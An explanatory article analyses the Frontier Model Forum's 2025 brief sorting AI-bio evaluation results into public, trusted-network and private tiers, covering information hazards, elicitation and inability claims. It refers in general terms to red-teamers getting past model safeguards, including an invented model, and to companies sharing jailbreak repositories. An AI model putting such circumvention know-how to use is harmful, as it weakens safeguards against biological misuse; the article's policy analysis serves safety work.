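# The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for AI-bio safety evaluations

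## What is the brief, and why did the Frontier Model Forum write it?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is a short set of guidelines on what AI developers should disclose after testing whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI companies, published it as an "issue brief" on March 18, 2025. It sorts information from these tests into three tiers: what to publish, what to share only with trusted networks of experts and officials, and what to keep private.

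The guidelines are voluntary. The Forum calls them preliminary, describes its recommendations as "general rather than absolute", and expects to change them as models become more capable and research on the hazards of disclosure continues. No regulator enforces the guidelines, and the brief contains no procedure for checking whether a company follows them.

If a developer shares the results of such a test, outside scientists can use them to check the developer's safety claims, repeat the test or improve on it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that openness gives the public more reason to trust the findings. But a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology may also be useful to someone who wants that help. The Forum wrote the brief to give developers a common way of handling this conflict.

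### The Forum and its AI-bio workstream

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023, as an industry body for the safe development of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time (Anthropic, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later, and all six companies were still members when the brief appeared. BBB National Programs' *AI Frontier Models and Voluntary Safety Standards* (2024), a notice for a talk in September 2024, lists the same six, as does the Forum's *Membership* page of June 2025.

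According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, and does not lobby. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board, so the brief covers test reports by the same companies that fund and oversee the Forum. Some of the reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets, serve a company as well as the public, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

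The brief came out of the Frontier Model Forum's AI-bio workstream, one of its standing programmes. In a 2024 progress update, the Forum reported that it had set up an internal group of biosafety experts and begun holding workshops with biosecurity specialists from academia, industry and government. The workstream's task is to find common ground on how AI might contribute to a biological attack, how to test for that, and which safeguards to use. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum warns that it will publish material there only "after careful review and deliberation by domain experts", because writing about AI and biological threats can create hazards of its own. The brief presumably went through that review, and if so, readers cannot know whether the reviewers removed anything.

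### What developers test, and how

The brief covers three kinds of evaluation, which the Frontier Model Forum had defined three months earlier in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score a model, usually automatically, so that they can repeat the test and compare models. A harmless benchmark might have 200 questions about why bread dough fails to rise.

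In red-teaming, people try to get a model to produce something it should withhold, changing their approach as the model responds. For example, testers might try to coax the ending of an unpublished novel out of a bookshop's chatbot.

An uplift study measures whether people do better at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. For example, an experimenter might ask two groups of beginners to assemble the same kind of flat-pack wardrobe, let one group use a chatbot and the other only an internet search, and count how many wardrobes each group successfully assembles.

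These methods can give very different impressions of the same technology. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes two contrasting results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, while leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%. But when the non-profit Active Site ran an uplift trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory, only four of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with the internet alone. The comparison is loose because the two tests did not necessarily use the same models. Still, someone who saw only the first result would worry much more than someone who saw only the second, and neither could judge the result without knowing what kind of test produced it.

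Testers also need a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and where an AI model would help them. A threat model for a museum might describe a visitor with no experience of burglary who learns from a chatbot which rooms lack an alarm, then hides in a cupboard until closing time. A professional thief might gain nothing from the same chatbot, so what is worth testing depends on the threat model.

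Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, by using better prompts, giving it tools, or fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). In the brief, the Frontier Model Forum mostly calls these methods "model enhancements". A model that fails an arithmetic test may pass it with a calculator. A low score therefore means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to raise it, which makes elicitation one of the more contested things to report.

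### Information hazards and attention hazards

The Forum argues for holding some results back using two terms that the brief doesn't define, information hazard and attention hazard. Both come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard arises from merely drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known". Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has to search among countless ways of doing it, and that a discussion that singles out a few especially promising ones shortens the search.

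Suppose a family keeps its savings in a garden shed. If a neighbour tells a burglar where the key hangs, he gives the burglar a fact he lacked, which is a simple example of an information hazard. Now suppose nobody talks, but the family puts up a large sign asking people to keep away from the shed. Everyone in the street could already see the shed, and the sign reveals nothing about the key, but the burglar now knows which shed to try first.

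In Bostrom's scheme, an attention hazard is one type of information hazard, alongside others such as the data hazard (a blueprint) and the idea hazard (the bare knowledge that something is possible). The Forum lists the two separately, as "information and attention hazards". The wording matters little, but a developer has to treat the two problems differently. It can remove a dangerous detail from a report and leave the rest intact, but it cannot as easily remove the news that its model is strong in a certain area of biology, since that is often the finding. Bostrom also observed that secrecy itself attracts interest. His example was *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

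Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, applied the idea to the life sciences. They saw no clear line between safe and dangerous biological information, since much of it is useful both for developing countermeasures and for spreading disease. How hazardous the information is also depends on who is likely to misuse it. Publishing a fact gives little to a sophisticated state that may well discover it anyway, but it may help many amateurs who would never have discovered it alone.

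Lewis and colleagues argue that openness and secrecy can both backfire. They report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a bioterror programme, a clear example of an attention hazard. Secrecy can keep information from people who would use it to build defences. They recommend disclosing information in whatever way most helps good actors relative to bad ones, and they call for more options between complete transparency and complete secrecy. The Forum's middle tier is one such option, although the Forum does not cite their paper.

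The Forum has since shown similar caution with research it funds. It announced in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it was funding a laboratory uplift study together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review all the results first, and its review will determine whether and when they are released.

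### From safety frameworks to reporting tiers

By mid-2024, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had signed the commitments that governments and companies announced at the AI Seoul Summit that May. In an update at the time, the Forum explained that each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will assess and address severe risks from its models, and in many of them developers commit to biological evaluations. A company that has made this commitment must then decide how much to disclose about its evaluations. In the same update, the Forum listed the disclosure of methods and data among the decisions that evaluators often have to make.

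Researchers outside the Forum had already proposed rules for who should receive which safety information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divided this information into three categories. Information on how a company develops and deploys a model would go only to government. The other two categories, information on risks and harms and information on the measures against them, would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own, which would reward participation and prevent free-riding.

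In an appendix on biosecurity, Kolt and colleagues gave examples in which a developer would send a list of the biological data in a model's training set only to government, but would share the results of biorisk evaluations, along with details of elicitation, with the wider group. They listed information hazards as one of the obstacles, since an attacker might intercept a report or a recipient might misuse it, and suggested that a developer could tell some government bodies more than others.

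Much of this resembles the later tiers. A large difference is that Kolt and colleagues focused mainly on reports to selected recipients and said little about the general public, for whom the Forum's first tier exists. It is unclear whether the Forum drew on their paper, which it does not cite. However, one of the paper's co-authors, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, was a panellist at an event on safety frameworks that the Forum held around the Paris summit.

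The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had asked for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. The Frontier Model Forum took up reporting norms for biology in its reply, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), dated December 3. Most of the letter lists research the Forum wanted to see: more rigorous threat models for cases where a general chatbot is used together with a specialised biology tool, evaluations to match those threat models, and studies of which bottlenecks a language model could remove in the process of creating a threat. The Forum discussed disclosure only in its last answer, where it wrote that national AI safety institutes were "well placed to help set norms" for balancing transparency against information and attention hazards.

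Fifteen weeks later the Forum published its own norms. This is consistent with "help set", which leaves room for others. But the brief describes government agencies as possible recipients of information and gives the institutes no special role in revising the tiers.

The taxonomy came out between the two, on December 20, 2024. In it, the Frontier Model Forum classified evaluations by method and by the capability tested. It also listed 18 public documents on biological evaluations, from full research papers to model cards, in which developers publish test results. The Forum noted that some of the blog posts and model cards may mention an evaluation without describing it in depth. So developers were publishing without a shared idea of how much a report should contain.

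The Forum also announced that it would next map specific threat models onto the taxonomy. No such map appeared; the workstream's next publication was the brief. The Forum gave no reason for the change. It may have done the mapping and withheld it, since it advises developers in the brief to share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, but this is a guess.

### Who wrote the brief

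The Frontier Model Forum says little about how it arrived at the tiers. It writes that the approach is "drawn from expert discussions" it held and reflects preliminary thinking across the member firms, and that relevant domain experts helped develop the guidelines. In the conclusion, it refers to an "emerging expert consensus". It does not name any authors or participants, or say how many people it consulted, how many of them came from outside the companies, or how they reached agreement.

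The Frontier Model Forum's annual report describes "bi-monthly" meetings (which could mean twice a month or every two months) of a working group of internal and external biosafety experts. These meetings "helped inform" the brief, the earlier taxonomy and another brief, from May 2025, on when a model's biological abilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum's workstream page lists fields from which it seeks advice, including virology, bioengineering and pandemic preparedness. Neither the report nor the page names a participant or explains how the group settled its disagreements.

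In one footnote to the brief, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may still disagree with its general categorisation. In another, on elicitation, it reports that many experts wanted developers to publish their methods but that "there was not sufficient consensus" to place them in the public tier. The group evidently required some level of agreement, which the Forum does not state, and a category that fell short of it went into a more restrictive tier. This fits the tiers' precautionary design, under which information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. It also means that a minority, possibly including the companies' own staff, may have been able to keep a category out of public reports by objecting. Without a list of participants, an outsider cannot tell whether the "consensus" was among biosecurity experts at large or among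 the people whom six companies and their Forum chose to invite.

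## What does the brief put in each tier?

In the brief, the Frontier Model Forum divides the information from an evaluation into 18 categories and assigns each one to a tier. It marks eight of them with an asterisk as results-dependent, meaning that a developer may choose a different tier based on the evaluation's results.

| Tier | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Research question | What the developer wanted to find out |
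| 1: public | Scientific domain | The field of biology, in general terms |
| 1: public | High-level methods | The type of test and its general subject |
| 1: public | Methods for public benchmarks | The full procedure |
| 1: public | Participant profile | The expertise and training of the people who took part |
| 1: public | Models tested* | The names of the models |
| 1: public | Task examples* | Sample questions or tasks |
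| 1: public | Analysis methodology* | How the testers calculated the results |
| 1: public | Main findings* | Headline scores and the overall level of risk |
| 1: public | Public benchmark results | The full results |
| 1: public | Study limitations | Weaknesses in the method or the data |
| 2: trusted networks | Fully specified threat models* | Who might cause harm and how, in detail |
| 2: trusted networks | In-depth methods | The full research design, including sensitive material |
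| 2: trusted networks | Detailed analysis and interpretation* | What the results imply about real-world risk |
| 2: trusted networks | Elicitation* | How the testers brought out the model's full ability |
| 3: private | Specific vulnerabilities* | How to exploit a particular model |
| 3: private | Training data | Data used to improve a model's score on a biology benchmark |
| 3: private | Private datasets | Unpublished test questions and similar material |

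### Tier 1: what to publish

Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, a public report should state the research question, the area of biology and the type of test. The developer may also name a narrower field, such as virology, and describe in general terms what a benchmark covers. For each benchmark, the report should include one example question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a later reporting standard from outside the Forum, contains much the same recommendations.

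Readers can learn a lot about how hard a test is from a single question. The description "questions about laboratory skills" could mean naming the parts of a microscope or working out why an experiment failed.

If a benchmark is already public, the Forum wants developers to report the methods and results in full. Anyone can look up the questions, so a full report reveals little more about the test, and it lets others repeat the evaluation. For a private benchmark, the public gets a summary, such as the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

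When people take part in an evaluation, the report should describe their expertise in biology and their experience with the model. It should also include their results or a human baseline, which is how people score on the same task. A model's score of 60% looks much more impressive if biology professors score 40% than if schoolchildren score 90%. The Forum thinks publishing these human scores "likely would not exacerbate risks".

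The main findings should include a general risk level, such as medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations. Mitigations are safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. In its earlier taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum explains that developers run many biological evaluations before adding these safeguards, to best measure what the model can do. A model could therefore have a high risk level before mitigation and a lower one afterwards, and a reader who saw only one level could easily misjudge the model.

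The developer should also explain how it calculated its results and acknowledge their limitations. For example, a study may have too few participants to detect a difference, or its results may not apply outside the laboratory.

### Tier 2: what to share with trusted networks

The trusted networks in Tier 2 consist of relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and "third-party facilitators". The Frontier Model Forum doesn't define "third-party facilitators", though in a footnote it gives itself as an example of a trusted network. It also doesn't explain who decides which researchers count as trusted.

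A full threat model contains much more detail than the research question in a public report. In the earlier museum example, the research question might be whether a chatbot helps an inexperienced visitor steal a painting. The full threat model would include which rooms lack an alarm and which cupboard is big enough to hide in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report published a month after the brief, describes how developers build such scenarios with domain experts, using historical data and the capabilities they expect models to have. The Forum wants developers to share less as the severity of the threat increases. For the most severe threats, it advises them to keep the full threat model mostly private, even from trusted networks.

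In-depth methods include details of experimental techniques, hazardous datasets and benchmarks a company has built for its own use. The Forum says that the methods of public benchmarks benefit from open discussion, while those of uplift studies "should remain among trusted networks, or kept private".

Interpretation is in Tier 2 because many evaluations test a proxy, a safer task that calls for similar abilities, rather than the dangerous task itself. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report gives two examples of common biology benchmarks that test proxy abilities: LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that may interest malicious actors. Someone then has to argue that a model with a high score on the proxy would also help with the dangerous task, and a detailed argument may describe that task. A public reader might therefore see the score and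 the risk level but not the reasoning that connects them.

Besides fine-tuning, elicitation can include scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in several steps. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that other researchers need details of the elicitation to interpret or reproduce a score, but it worries that publishing them could draw attention to dangerous abilities and help people misuse the model.

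### Tier 3: what to keep private

The Frontier Model Forum allows a developer to share Tier 3 ("private") information with those responsible for guarding against the model's risks, including government agencies "when appropriate". Government agencies also belong to the trusted networks of Tier 2, so an agency might receive information from both tiers. But the Forum limits Tier 3 information, such as vulnerabilities and private datasets, to people who need it to make a decision. A health ministry might receive a detailed account of an evaluation without learning how to defeat the model's safeguards, while a national security agency might receive both.

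A specific vulnerability is a weakness in a particular model that an attacker could exploit by a particular method, for example to make it produce hazardous information. The Forum says reports of such vulnerabilities could go to the model's developer, its deployer (the company that offers it to users), the evaluator and national security groups.

The training data category covers only the specific data that made a model better at a biology benchmark. The Forum wants developers to keep this data private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to protect commercial interests. Developers may still announce that they excluded some kinds of data from training, such as virology data.

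Private datasets are mostly unpublished test questions. They can be hazardous or commercially valuable, and protecting them also helps keep them out of models' training data. If a model has trained on the questions, it may remember the answers, and its score no longer shows what it can do. In its technical report, the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check that this has not happened.

### How information moves between tiers

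A developer may share a vulnerability more widely once it has fixed the problem or after a set period, for which the Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months. An unfixed flaw could therefore, in principle, leave Tier 3 after a year. The Forum does not specify when the period begins, or whether "more widely" means trusted networks or the general public. The time limit matters most for models that people can download and run themselves, since a developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers.

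Before then, a developer may warn trusted networks that a model has an exploitable weakness, as long as it doesn't identify the model or the method.

Private datasets can also move to Tier 2. In a footnote, the Forum suggests that evaluators may want to share proprietary test sets through trusted networks to help with safety assessments. Similarly, in June 2025, the Forum announced that the dataset for the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting benchmark, was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology. A second set that the Forum helped to fund, of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was still awaiting an information hazard review.

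Members of the Frontier Model Forum now share information about vulnerabilities more widely than a strict reading of Tier 3 would allow. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published ten days after the brief, reported that all the Forum's member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including those related to biological weapons. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories", which are collections of ways to get past a model's safeguards.

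The brief lists these companies under Tier 2, as "other AI model developers". The exchange may still be consistent with the brief, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, which makes it relevant to decisions at both. The Forum hasn't said whether the collections included unfixed flaws or anything about biology. In May 2026, the Forum wrote in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum was then still exploring how to share information with governments.

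How much a developer should disclose also depends on the overall result of the evaluation. Some experts want developers to be more open in every category when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer may keep most potentially harmful information private and publish only a high-level account, such as the overall risk level.

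### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Plover. The model, the tests and all the numbers here are invented.

Plover correctly answers 312 of the 400 questions (78%) on a public biology benchmark. On the developer's private benchmark of 50 harder questions, it gets 21 right (42%), while a panel of biologists averages 30 (60%). The developer also runs an uplift study in which 40 people with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless laboratory task. Seven of the 20 who use Plover complete it, compared with six of the 20 who use only the internet.

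Before the tests, engineers spent 120 hours on elicitation. They fine-tuned Plover on 3,000 biology questions and connected it to a search tool. A red-teamer also found a way of phrasing requests that got past Plover's safeguards, and the developer fixed this weakness before publishing its report. The developer concludes that Plover is below its danger threshold.

In another version of this example, Plover instead gets 44 of the 50 private questions right (88%), and 16 of the 20 people who use it complete the laboratory task, while the internet group's result stays at six. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the threshold that the Forum's members broadly share, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum advises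 developers to use several evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed this threshold, since one is unlikely to settle it. In this version, the developer considers all its evidence and decides that Plover has crossed the threshold.

| Information about Plover | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk level | Public | Public |
| Public benchmark methods and score | Public | Public |
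| Private benchmark score | Public | Trusted networks or private |
| Uplift study result | Public | Trusted networks or private |
| Description of the 40 participants | Public | Public, but less specific |
| Example question from the private benchmark | Public, with redactions | Trusted networks if redactions are not enough |
| Full threat model | Trusted networks | Mostly private if the threat is very severe |
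| Full design of the uplift study | Trusted networks or private | Trusted networks or private |
| Detailed interpretation of the scores | Trusted networks | Trusted networks or private |
| Fine-tuning method | Trusted networks | Trusted networks or private |
| The way past the safeguards | Private until fixed | Private until fixed |
| The 3,000 training questions | Private | Private |
| The 50 private benchmark questions | Private | Private, or trusted networks for safety testing |

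The developer could withhold the information in the right-hand column but doesn't have to, because the Forum writes only that researchers "may choose" to keep such information private. If the developer withholds it, the public won't see the results of the private benchmark and the uplift study, which are the two that changed. The public will still see the 78% on the public benchmark, but that score is the same in both versions, so it doesn't reflect the change.

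The choice of tier also depends largely on the developer's judgement. In its brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" help has no agreed definition. If only 10 of the 20 people with Plover had completed the task, one company might have published the result while another kept it private, and both could claim to have followed the tiers.

### Where the text is unclear

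The entry on elicitation is inconsistent. The Frontier Model Forum's table places "High-Level Model Enhancements" in Tier 2, but the matching description is headed "Details of Model Enhancements", and a footnote suggests that developers could publish high-level principles, such as the use of tools, or an estimate of the hours spent. The most sensible reading is that the details belong in Tier 2 and a general outline may be public, in which case "High-Level" in the table is probably a mistake. Under this reading, Plover's developer could publish that it spent 120 hours and used a search tool, both of which it would withhold if it relied on the table alone. Experts disagreed about this category, which may explain the inconsistency.

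The brief's two pieces of advice on naming models are hard to reconcile. The Forum wants a report to name a model if the results would not significantly increase biological risk, "or if the model is already publicly available". It accepts that naming a public model may add to the hazard, but thinks naming it gives outside security experts a chance to reduce the problem. Later, the brief advises against publishing which model was tested if that model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase the risk, and it makes no exception there for public models.

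Suppose the developer had found the way past Plover's safeguards after the release and had not yet fixed it. It should then name Plover under the first rule but not under the second. If it had tested five models, it could list all five without revealing which one was vulnerable, but this would not work with only one model in the report. Listing all five would fit the Forum's advice not to draw "undue attention" to especially vulnerable models.

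The tiers conflict less sharply over uplift studies. The Forum wants the public to know that a study was a controlled trial, who took part and how they performed, but it wants the methods kept private or within trusted networks. A developer can do both by publishing an outline and withholding the full design. But the Forum doesn't indicate how much detail the outline should contain, and a result such as "seven of 20 people completed a laboratory task" means little to a reader who doesn't know what the task was.

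The asterisks also don't mark every category where reporting depends on the results. The scientific domain and the participant profile have none, but the Forum says in footnotes that developers may be less specific about both, depending on the results. With these two, at least ten of the 18 categories are results-dependent. The Forum wrote in the brief that it aimed to refine the guidelines further, but in September 2026 its *Publications* page still listed the March 2025 brief and no revised version.

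## How do the tiers weigh transparency against hazard, and does the reasoning hold?

In the brief, the Frontier Model Forum weighs two benefits of disclosure, public trust and better science, against the worry that reports on misuse "may unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand". Disclosure helps science partly by letting researchers compare studies to learn which kinds of test work best.

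### The "high confidence" rule

When openness and safety conflict, the Forum's precautionary rule is that a developer should share information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that this won't lead to information or attention hazards. A developer who is unsure keeps the information in the narrower tier, without having to show that it is dangerous.

The opposite default would be to publish everything unless someone can identify a specific hazard. Suppose a developer has ten details about a test. Experts agree that three are harmless and two are dangerous, but they disagree about the other five. The developer would publish three details under the Forum's rule and eight under the opposite default. The choice of default therefore matters only for doubtful information, which is common in biology.

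STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has nearly the opposite default. It lists 28 things a model report should contain, and a developer may leave out details it reasonably believes are hazardous if it shows them to an independent body.

The best argument for withholding details is that a developer can publish them later but can't recall them once strangers have read them. However, releasing a model can be just as irreversible, especially if people can download it. If the withheld details conceal a mistake in the safety tests, outsiders may discover it only after the model has spread.

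Taken literally, the rule would also leave very little in Tier 1, because almost any true statement about a model's biological abilities might attract someone's attention. The Forum applies looser tests elsewhere in the brief, describing public information as posing "minimal" hazards and private information as having risks that would outweigh its benefits. It also favours naming models that are already public, despite the added hazard. Weighing benefits against harms in this way is more workable than demanding near-certainty of no harm, but the Forum gives developers no method for estimating them.

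### Should elicitation methods be public?

Many experts, though too few for a consensus, wanted elicitation methods in Tier 1. The argument for publishing them is that a score is hard to interpret without them. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model for which a company could honestly report any of three scores. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and it reaches 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the testers count the best of five attempts.

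The Forum worries that publication would draw attention to dangerous abilities, but a high score on a public benchmark does the same, and the Forum wants developers to publish that in full. A better objection is that a description of elicitation can serve as instructions. If a developer reveals exactly how it fine-tuned a mediocre biology model into a good one, someone with a similar downloadable model could copy the procedure. The instructions are less useful for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, unless the developer lets customers fine-tune it.

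The hazard of describing a test depends largely on the level of detail. "We gave the model a search tool, five attempts and two minutes per question" shows readers how hard the testers tried and is of almost no use to an attacker. The exact wording that defeated a safeguard is far more useful to an attacker, and McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold it. At minimum, they want a list of the methods used. For full credit, they also want the resource limits, an account of how the testers designed the prompts, and a description of any fine-tuning data.

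The Forum suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent, but hours don't show the quality of the work, since a team can spend 120 hours on a bad prompt. For ordinary methods such as tools and repeated attempts, the experts who wanted publication seem to have the better case. Their case is weaker for fine-tuning, where it may be hard to describe the method usefully without giving readers instructions they could follow.

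### Claims that a model lacks an ability

A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. It can use an inability claim, which is the claim that the model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness in every category for inability claims, because the tests have found little that could help an attacker and because outsiders need to be able to check the claim.

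The first reason holds for facts about the model itself, but it doesn't extend to "every category". If a model can't help a beginner in the laboratory, knowing its poor score won't help the beginner either. But a detailed threat model remains hazardous after one model fails to help with it, because a reader could try again with a better model or without one. Test questions that contain dangerous information remain hazardous too.

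The first reason also assumes that the developer is right that the model is harmless. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers elicited it poorly, or that the model's safeguards made it refuse. In the last two cases, the developer would unknowingly be publishing details about a dangerous model.

That possibility strengthens the second reason, since outsiders may catch the error. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example of how a test can miss an improvement. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as an earlier model, o1, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44%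 to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had stated the format in its report, so readers could see that the two sets of scores came from different versions.

A low score also proves much less when the test is very hard. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers decide before testing which scores would rule out an ability. In their example, a model that does worse than science undergraduates on a multiple-choice test probably can't give expert help with laboratory problems, because the test is easier than the real task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cautions that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory. A reader who learns only that a model "failed" can't judge how hard the test was, whether the threshold was set in advance, or how well the result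 predicts laboratory performance.

As models improve, developers will be able to make fewer inability claims. The extra openness would then apply to fewer reports, and more reports would fall under the advice to be less open about dangerous models.

### When silence becomes a signal

The Forum allows developers to publish details about safe models and withhold them for models that cross a capability threshold. If developers do this, readers could take missing details as a sign that a model has crossed the threshold.

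Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. Suppose also that developers always withhold the details for dangerous models, and withhold them for a fifth of safe models because they run out of time or want to protect trade secrets. Out of 100 models, 10 dangerous and 18 safe ones would have reports without details. A reader who sees such a report should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36% (10 out of 28). If developers always published the details for safe models, the estimate would rise to 100%.

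*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) formalizes this problem. An AI system has information on whether a defender is strong or weak, and it can reveal this publicly to help the defender. It speaks up when the defender is strong, because an attacker who knows this will not attack. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than without the AI system. The problem disappears if the system can commit in advance to messages that reveal nothing.

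Real attackers and companies are more complicated, but a developer could use a similar remedy by deciding before testing which items it will publish regardless of the results. It would then have to publish less about safe models or more about dangerous ones.

In the Forum's defence, a developer can still publish the overall risk level. If the published rating is high, nobody needs to infer the risk from missing details. Publishing the rating largely answers the worry about silence, because the public learns the most important fact and attackers get no instructions. But the Forum marks the main findings as results-dependent, and it warns that even a high-level finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new biological threat.

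A published rating also gives outsiders little to check. For a dangerous model, the most important claim to check is usually that the safeguards work. A drop from "high" before mitigation to "medium" afterwards could decide whether a company releases the model, but the public may have to take it on trust. Openness therefore falls as the stakes rise. Publishing details does become more hazardous, but the need for someone outside the company to examine the evidence also grows.

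Developers could at least make their omissions visible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for evaluation reports, asks evaluators to explain how they balance transparency against misuse, which audiences received the results at each stage, and how they address "file-drawer" risks (that some evaluations go unreported). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators who review a developer from within, describes a similar minimum. The developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. The Forum's brief has no such requirement, so when a report contains no uplift study, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld one or never ran one.

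### Hazards and trade secrets

The Frontier Model Forum's reasons for withholding training data and privately built benchmarks are partly commercial. A benchmark of harmless laboratory questions might be expensive to build and useful to a competitor but useless to an attacker.

The precautionary rule is meant to prevent harm to the public, so it gives no reason to withhold questions that everyone is confident are harmless. A company may have other good reasons to protect such a benchmark. Commercial secrecy also calls for a different remedy, because a developer can often show a trade secret to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, while some hazardous information is risky even in a reviewer's hands.

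Outsiders can't easily tell why a developer has left out a detail. Reed and colleagues found gaps in how published reports described elicitation, and suggested that the developers might fear helping attackers or might consider the information commercially valuable. The Forum doesn't ask developers to give a reason for each omission. Giving one would take them little effort and would make it harder to present a trade secret as a biosecurity precaution.

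Evaluators also keep information private to stop developers from gaming a test. SecureBio says in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that for some private evaluations, it doesn't share the solutions with the companies whose models it tests. It reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't improve their scores on particular tasks. The Forum's tiers, written mainly for developers, hardly address evaluators withholding information from them.

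### Does a trusted network exist?

Tier 2 can work only if developers have a secure way of sharing information, a known set of recipients, and rules on what the recipients may do with it. The brief lists possible recipients but leaves the rest open. On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement, signed by all six member firms, that fills part of this gap. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats (attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them) and "capabilities of concern".

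According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 12, 2026, the agreement lets recipients use the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including designing benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. The Forum also distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Two days later, in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

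Neither the agreement, as the Forum describes it, nor the May 2026 brief lists evaluation results as a category, though some results would fit anyway. If red-teamers found a way past a model's safeguards, that would be a vulnerability, and a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon would reveal a capability of concern. The full design of an uplift study, or a test that found no dangerous ability, fits less clearly. The agreement may therefore not cover the evidence behind inability claims, which some experts most want outsiders to check. The Forum reported in its February 2026 update that it had used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets, but did not mention members exchanging test results.

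The agreement also leaves out most of the audience for Tier 2. Of the recipients named in the brief, it covers only other AI developers, and only the six that belong to the Forum, so it excludes government agencies, independent researchers and vendors. The Forum plans to add other frontier AI companies first. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, still counted six member firms when he testified to a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

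Extending the network may be difficult. In the May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. A company might hesitate to show worrying results to an agency that could act against it, or to give its elicitation methods to competitors, who could use them to build better products. The limits on use address misuse by competitors, although a company may find it hard to tell whether a competitor respects them.

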